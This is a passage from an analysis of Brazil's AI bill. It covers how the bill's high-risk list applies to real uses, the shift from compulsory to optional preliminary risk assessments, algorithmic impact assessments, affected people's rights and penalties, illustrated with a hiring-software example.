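ITS Rio tried to find out by comparing the June list with 110 uses of AI in Brazil. It gathered them by asking different sectors, with help from the Brazilian AI association Abria, and by searching Brazilian publications and fields such as health, farming, education and finance. For each use, the researchers recorded the problem it addressed, how it worked, which state it came from and which sector it served.

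They judged 38 of the 110, or 35%, to be potentially high-risk:

| Item on the June list | Matching uses |
|---|---|
| Health | 17 |
| Education | 5 |
| Courts | 4 |
| Work | 3 |
| Investigations by administrative authorities | 3 |
| Access to essential services | 2 |
| Emergency calls and priorities | 2 |
| Biometrics | 2 |
| Infrastructure, autonomous vehicles, police crime analysis, borders, online content | 0 |

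ITS Rio compared its 35% with the 18% in a similar European study by the appliedAI Initiative, and with the 10% in the EU's 2021 impact assessment. The two studies' samples were very different, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the Brazilian bill is much stricter than the European law. Health made up 42% of the Brazilian sample, farming 25% and education 16%. The European study's leading fields were marketing and sales, customer service and human resources. Under either law, a sample with a lot of medical software will probably contain more high-risk systems than one with a lot of marketing tools.

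ITS Rio warned that its sample did not reflect the Brazilian market, so the 35% is not an estimate for the country. Researchers would need to apply both laws to the same systems to compare how strict they are.

The study is more useful on how hard the list is to apply. It describes one system that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients and another that helps doctors keep up with medical literature. ITS Rio argued that both could count as helping with diagnoses and procedures, though the first is clearly more dangerous. The relevant-risk condition probably separates them, since a doctor reads the literature summary before treating anyone. ITS Rio's argument is more convincing for education, where it could not easily classify software that personalises teaching or manages a school's paperwork.

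It also argued that high-risk systems cost more to develop and maintain and attract less funding. That is plausible, given that ITS Rio had earlier counted 28 duties specific to high-risk systems in the bill and only 10 in the AI Act. But the study did not measure the costs, and the number of duties is weak evidence of how expensive each one is.

### Adding uses and refining the list

The list in Article 14 is illustrative, so regulators can extend it. Under Article 15 of the June report, the SIA must consider how likely and severe the harm is, and base its decision on at least one of twelve criteria. Several concern the harm, such as whether it is irreversible, discriminatory or a threat to health. Others concern the people affected, especially children and vulnerable groups, or wider dangers to elections, cybersecurity and reliable information. Regulators can also consider a system's record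 of harm and whether its opacity makes it hard to supervise.

One criterion is the extent and likelihood of a system's benefits. Read literally, the phrase "at least one" would let regulators classify a use as high-risk because it is very beneficial. Gomes presumably meant benefits to count against a high-risk classification, but this isn't in the June wording.

Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis before any change. The coordinating authority issues general rules, while each sector's regulator can define the items for its field and list uses that are or are not high-risk. A health regulator could therefore decide whether ITS Rio's literature tool is high-risk. But a regulator close to its industry could also weaken the law by exempting too many uses.

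The courts might have no sector authority, because the June text defines one as a body of the federal executive. ITS Rio matched the item on the courts with the National Council of Justice, which oversees the judiciary but isn't part of the executive.

In November Gomes reconsidered the first of the twelve criteria, large-scale use, and removed it by accepting an amendment from Lucas. He explained that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. But the June criterion was based on how many people a system affected, over how large an area, for how long and how often. It did not mention training data, so a model trained on millions of records but used in one clinic would not have met it.

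A better argument for the change is that scale alone is a poor measure of danger. Millions of people use spelling checkers, which pose little risk. But the same small error rate does much more damage in a system that handles millions of benefit claims than in one that handles a few hundred. Regulators can still consider scale when they judge the severity of harm, though they can no longer use it as the one criterion that Article 15 requires.

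CGI.br wants the Chamber to keep the list open, because new uses will appear that the bill does not mention. It suggested that the Chamber consider adding an item for harmful deepfakes, including political disinformation. It also asked that regulators not expand the list automatically or indefinitely, that they give explicit technical reasons for each addition, and that companies get reasonable time to adapt.

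## Who decides a system's risk class, and what follows from it?

The company that builds or uses an AI system first decides its risk class, and regulators can overrule that decision. Gomes's June 2024 version required companies to make the decision formally before marketing or using the system. His November version made this step optional.

### The preliminary assessment in the June report

Article 12 of the June text published by the Senado Federal required developers and deployers to carry out a preliminary assessment, checking the system against the bill's criteria to determine its risk class. Developers of general-purpose systems, which can do many different jobs, also had to consider the uses they could reasonably expect.

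Suppose a retail chain buys the ranking software from the earlier hiring example, in which 500 people apply and a manager interviews the top ten. Under the June text, both the software company and the chain would have to assess the system. Their assessments would be quick because the high-risk list includes screening and evaluating candidates, without further conditions.

Both companies would have to keep their assessments for five years, whatever risk class they had chosen. This mattered most for systems classed as low-risk, because a regulator could later check how the company had reached that classification. Developers would also have to share their assessments with the coordinating authority, on terms a regulation would set. Public bodies would have to publish theirs.

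The authority, together with the sector's regulators, could reclassify a system after notifying the company and hearing its defence. It could also order a full algorithmic impact assessment if it gave reasons. Sector regulators could decide when companies were allowed to simplify or skip the preliminary assessment.

A company that thought its system wasn't high-risk could send the authorities a petition explaining why, along with its preliminary assessment. It could instead record its view and wait to see whether anyone disagreed, but a petition might bring an earlier answer. The June text left the procedure to regulation and did not say how the company should treat its system while it waited for a response.

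Companies could also use the exemption for intermediate tools to keep a system out of the high-risk class. It didn't cover the ranking, but the chain could probably have used it for a program that only converted 500 CVs to the same format before the manager read them all.

### Why Gomes made the assessment voluntary

The November supplement made the assessment optional, providing that companies "may" carry it out. Gomes told the committee that this would encourage a proactive approach to risk instead of "mere regulatory compliance", according to the Senado Federal's transcript. He expected incentives to persuade companies to do the assessment anyway. The change came partly from an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, which also gave sector regulators a larger role. According to Senado Federal records, Gomes rejected amendment 135, which would have deleted the section on preliminary assessments.

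Gomes's reasoning is not very convincing. Some companies would treat a compulsory assessment as a formality, but making it optional lets them skip it and gives them no reason to take it more seriously.

A better argument for the change is that the June version required an assessment of every system within the law's scope, including the spelling checkers and computer opponents that Gomes had called trivial. A bakery with a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would have had to assess it and keep the record for five years, unless a regulator waived the duty.

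But the November wording removed a company's duty to record why it treated a system as low-risk, even for serious cases. If a regulator asks for the reasons two years later, the company may have nothing to show, or may come up with them after the fact.

CGI.br called the optional assessment contradictory. It argued that under risk-based regulation, companies do part of the work of identifying and managing risk, so it makes little sense to excuse them from it. Companies need the assessment to find out whether their system is banned, high-risk or neither. The committee added that the assessment could be a short comparison of the system with the legal criteria, perhaps on a regulator's form.

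The committee also pointed to the EU's AI Act. Under Article 6(4), a provider that thinks its system isn't high-risk, even though it is on the Act's high-risk list, must document that view before marketing the system and must register the system. This duty is much narrower than the one in the June report. The bakery would be exempt, but a company that claimed its hiring software wasn't high-risk would still have to explain why in writing. Gomes could have met most of the objections to the June duty by narrowing it in this way, and still kept a record for the listed systems.

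Some senators thought the November text wasn't voluntary enough. Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda nº* 171 (2024), noted that Article 12 made the preliminary assessment optional while Article 25 still required developers of high-risk systems to share it with the authorities. He also noted that regulators could waive the assessment, which is pointless if it is optional. The waiver made sense in June, when the assessment was compulsory, and Gomes seems to have left it in when he made the assessment optional.

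De Jesus wanted to add the word "voluntary" and delete the waiver. His amendment would also have let the authority order a company to carry out a preliminary assessment, which would have partly filled the gap in the records. The Senate-approved version of Article 12 keeps the waiver and doesn't include the word "voluntary".

### The incentives, and two proposals to restore the duty

The Senate-approved text, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede quotes it, describes the preliminary assessment as good practice that can count in the company's favour when the authority decides on a penalty. Under the same text, the company may also get priority in procedures that check whether its system conforms to the rules. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the company can also use the results to help show that it meets the law's safety, transparency and ethical requirements.

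These incentives are probably weakest where an assessment would be most useful. A company with an obviously harmless product loses little by writing one, but a company with a borderline product might worry that a written finding of high risk would prove it knew about its duties. A lighter penalty also gives little incentive to a company that doesn't expect a regulator to check.

In 2025 Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory for every developer, distributor and deployer. It argued that this would not affect innovation at all, because the law already excludes research and development before a system reaches the market. That is overstated, since companies would still have to pay for the assessment at launch, but a short comparison with the list should cost little.

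The coalition's draft keeps the two rewards. It still describes the assessment as good practice, even though it is a legal duty. It gives very small companies, small companies and startups as examples of those that regulators could excuse or offer a simpler procedure. These companies would still have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems if their systems were high-risk. The coalition wanted to stop large groups from avoiding the law by leaving risky development to small firms and buying them later.

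Under this part of the proposal, a startup excused from the assessment might not realise that the heavier duties apply to it, and it would have no record of its reasoning. CGI.br's draft avoids this problem by letting regulators simplify the assessment but not waive it. It also removes the rewards, which are hardly necessary if the assessment is compulsory.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

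The preliminary assessment sorts systems into risk classes. High-risk systems then undergo an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how they could affect people's fundamental rights.

Under the June text, a company had to carry out an impact assessment if the preliminary assessment found a high risk. Read literally, that text let a company that wrongly classed its own system as low-risk skip the impact assessment until the authority intervened. The December text that Zanatta and Rielli describe, which the Senate passed almost unchanged, requires an impact assessment if the system is high-risk under the law, whether or not the company has carried out a preliminary assessment.

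This trigger is formally stricter than June's, because a company can't escape the duty by getting the first step wrong. But the authority may find it harder to discover that a company has failed to meet it. The November text did keep the power to reclassify systems and order impact assessments, as de Jesus's amendment shows.

The June text gave the work to people with technical, scientific, regulatory and legal knowledge, and let the authority decide when they had to come from outside the company. Article 27 named four stages without defining them. For the retail chain, they might work like this:

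1. **Preparation.** The team describes what the software is for, how it works, what data it uses and whom it affects. It finds that the software learned from the chain's past hiring decisions.
2. **Understanding the risk.** The team looks for ways the ranking could harm applicants, and estimates how likely and serious each harm is and how many people it could affect. If managers used to favour men, for example, the software may have learned to do the same.
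3. **Mitigation.** The chain removes data that stands in for sex, tests the ranking again, and has a manager read a sample of the low-ranked applications. It names someone to deal with the risks that remain.
4. **Monitoring.** The chain checks the results after each round of hiring. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply, and the top ten includes nine men and one woman. The software has then picked 3% of the men and 0.5% of the women. Ten people are too few to prove bias, but the same pattern over several rounds would call for a closer look.

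The company also had to record the system's benefits, the staff training it provided and what it told the public about remaining risks. If harm could be irreversible or hard to reverse, the company had to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. If it later discovered an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights, it had to immediately tell the authorities and the people affected.

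The June text called for public participation, especially from vulnerable groups, "whenever possible" and depending on the risk and the company's size. The chain might consult a union and an organisation for disabled jobseekers. But the duty was fairly weak, because regulators could simplify or waive it.

Zanatta and Rielli reported that by late November Gomes had removed provisions on workers' participation in impact assessments, in response to requests from the national industry confederation. Workers therefore lost their specific right to take part when an employer assesses a system such as hiring software. The December text does let companies work with the authority on the general criteria for the assessments and how often to update them.

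| | June report | Senate-approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A preliminary assessment that finds high risk, or an order from the authority | The system's high-risk status |
| Who owes it | Developers, distributors and deployers | The developer or deployer that puts the system on the market, according to its role |
| Method | Four stages and a detailed list of contents | The company's own method, covering at least risks and benefits to rights, mitigation and how well it works |
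| Timing | Throughout the system's life, with updates at least after significant changes | Before the system goes on the market, with later updates at intervals set under the law |
| Publication | Conclusions, subject to trade secrets | Conclusions, subject to trade secrets |

Both texts let a company prepare the assessment together with the impact report that Brazil's data protection law may require. This would save the chain some work, since job applications contain a lot of personal data.

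The chain could dispute that it owes an assessment. It uses the ranking software in its own personnel department and doesn't sell it, so it could argue that only the software company put the system "on the market" and owes the assessment. But the rule names deployers as well as developers, and deployers are by definition those who use a system. Even so, the June wording left less room for the chain's argument. The chain's own assessment matters because the software company may know little about the chain's jobs or applicants.

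### Other duties and rights

The June text also required companies to document how they built and used a high-risk system, test its reliability and security, and keep automatic logs that could reveal errors or discrimination. They had to use suitable and representative data, take measures against bias and make the results explainable. These duties were subject to "reasonable efforts" and the state of the art, and sector regulators could relax them.

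Public bodies had additional duties. They had to consult the public before using a high-risk system that could discriminate, and to stop using any high-risk system whose risks they could not remove or substantially reduce. The June text required private companies to reduce risks as far as possible, but did not generally require them to stop using a system if they could not reduce its risks substantially.

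People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, contest the result and seek human review. Under the June version, a rejected applicant could ask what data the software had used and where it came from, which criteria it had applied to her, how much it had contributed to the decision, and how to challenge it. The company could limit its answer to protect trade secrets. It could also refuse human review if it showed that review was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it had to find another effective way to reconsider her case.

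The June text gave these rights to people affected by any system with "relevant legal effects", even if the system wasn't high-risk. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the December text gives them to people affected by high-risk systems. The June text also gave everyone a right to some human participation in AI decisions, adjusted to the context, whatever the system's risk level. Zanatta and Rielli list the universal rights in the December text as information, privacy and non-discrimination. Gomes thus made people's rights depend more on a system's risk class, while also making it optional for companies to determine that class.

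The risk class can also affect liability. Brazil's Civil Code makes people liable without fault for harm caused by activities that are risky by nature. Under the June text, judges were to consider the bill's high-risk classification when applying that rule. A rejected applicant who sued over discrimination would therefore have had another reason to show that the ranking software was high-risk.

### Penalties

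The maximum fine in the Senate-approved text is R$50 million per infraction or, for a private company, up to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The June report had the same figures. The wording leaves some doubt about whether R$50 million also caps the percentage. This matters only when 2% of revenue exceeds R$50 million. For a group with revenue of R$10 billion, for example, 2% is R$200 million.

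The June text also allowed warnings, publication of the infraction, suspension of the system and bans on using particular databases. These penalties applied to breaches of any part of the law, so a company could face them even over a low-risk system. For a prohibited system, the authority had to impose at least a fine and, if the offender was a company, suspend some or all of its activities. Public bodies could face most of the penalties but not fines.

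When deciding on a penalty, the authority had to consider factors including the harm, the company's good faith, its cooperation and its internal safeguards. Under the Senate-approved text, these factors include whether the company voluntarily carried out a preliminary assessment.

### The hiring software under the Senate-approved text

The retail chain would have committed an infraction under the June text if it had started using the software without a preliminary assessment. This is lawful under the Senate-approved text, but the software is still likely to be high-risk, because recruitment and screening remain on the high-risk list. The chain could argue that serious harm to applicants is unlikely, but it would have no written analysis to support this.

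An applicant whom the software ranked 300th asks for an explanation. She has a right to know that she was dealing with an AI system, whatever its risk class, but she has a right to an explanation only if the system is high-risk. The chain replies that the software only helps the manager organise applications. Under the June version, a regulator could have asked for the chain's preliminary assessment and checked this answer against it. Under the later version, the applicant has to persuade the regulator to investigate without knowing much about how the software works.

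Her complaint would probably go to the ANPD, which covers economic activities that lack a sector regulator, because general hiring has no obvious one. If the ANPD finds that the software is high-risk, the chain must respect her rights and meet the duties that apply to its role. The chain can ask the software company for the information it needs for an impact assessment, but the company may withhold trade secrets. The ANPD could also penalise the chain for duties it has already missed. Skipping the preliminary assessment would not itself be punishable, but the chain would have no such assessment to offer in its defence.
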